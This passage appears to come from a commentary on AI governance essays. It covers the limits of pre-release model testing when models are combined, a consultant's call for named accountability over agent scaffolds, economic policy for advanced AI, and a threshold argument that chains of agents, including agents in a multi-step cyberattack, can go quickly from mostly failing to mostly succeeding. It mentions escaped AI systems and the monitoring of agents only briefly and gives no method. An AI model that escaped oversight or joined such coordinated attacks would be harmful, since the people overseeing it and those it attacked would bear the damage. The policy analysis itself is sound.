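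This is a problem for the pre-release tests Hassabis proposed in July. Models that are safe separately may do something dangerous together, and a customer may connect them months after the tests. Examiners can't try every combination, since fifty models and tools can form more than two million groups of five. Hassabis wants the standards body to test how models behave as agents, which would help, but somebody would also have to supervise the businesses that assemble and run the groups.

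Neely, a consultant in Sydney who advises companies on AI governance, raises a similar concern. According to him, Bratton and colleagues argue that good performance does not depend on whether a human, an AI system or a mixed group fills a role. Neely agrees about the quality of the work but not about accountability, and he wants a named person to answer for the whole system. Because the system may keep changing, he thinks a regulator should ask who designed the scaffold, what it may do, and who is responsible when it does something nobody intended.

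This is a sensible addition, and Bratton and colleagues could probably accept it. An executive who is responsible would have a strong reason to make sure somebody reads the complaints. But responsibility alone does not enable anyone to spot a problem in time, so Neely's proposal would work best alongside the kind of monitoring Shah and Dragan recommend.

Neely's reply is one of the few published criticisms of an institute essay. The institute's directors wanted broad debate, and this is a modest start, though the institute was less than three months old in early December.

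### The economic essays

In "Economic policy for AGI", Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption from advanced AI. Such policies matter more for the structural risks that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper set aside, such as people's gradual loss of influence over events. They would do little to stop a hacker or an escaped AI system. Structural risks are a natural subject for an institute that wants to reach governments and the public.

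The right economic policy depends partly on how suddenly the disruption comes. Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, examined that question with Andrew Koh and Legg in October. They argue that tests of a single AI system miss much of what matters, because the economy will change when agents can coordinate beyond certain thresholds.

A threshold could arise when a project depends on every agent succeeding. Suppose a project has ten steps, each handled by a different agent, and a single failure ruins it. If each agent succeeds 90% of the time, the project succeeds only about 35% of the time. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the project succeeds about 90% of the time. An employer might find the first group useless and the second good enough to replace a department, although each agent had improved by only nine percentage points.

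The same calculation applies to a cyberattack with ten steps. If success depends on a threshold, attacks by groups of agents could go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in a short time. Hassabis expects the small incidents of 2026 to serve as early warnings of larger ones, but defenders would then have little time to act on them.
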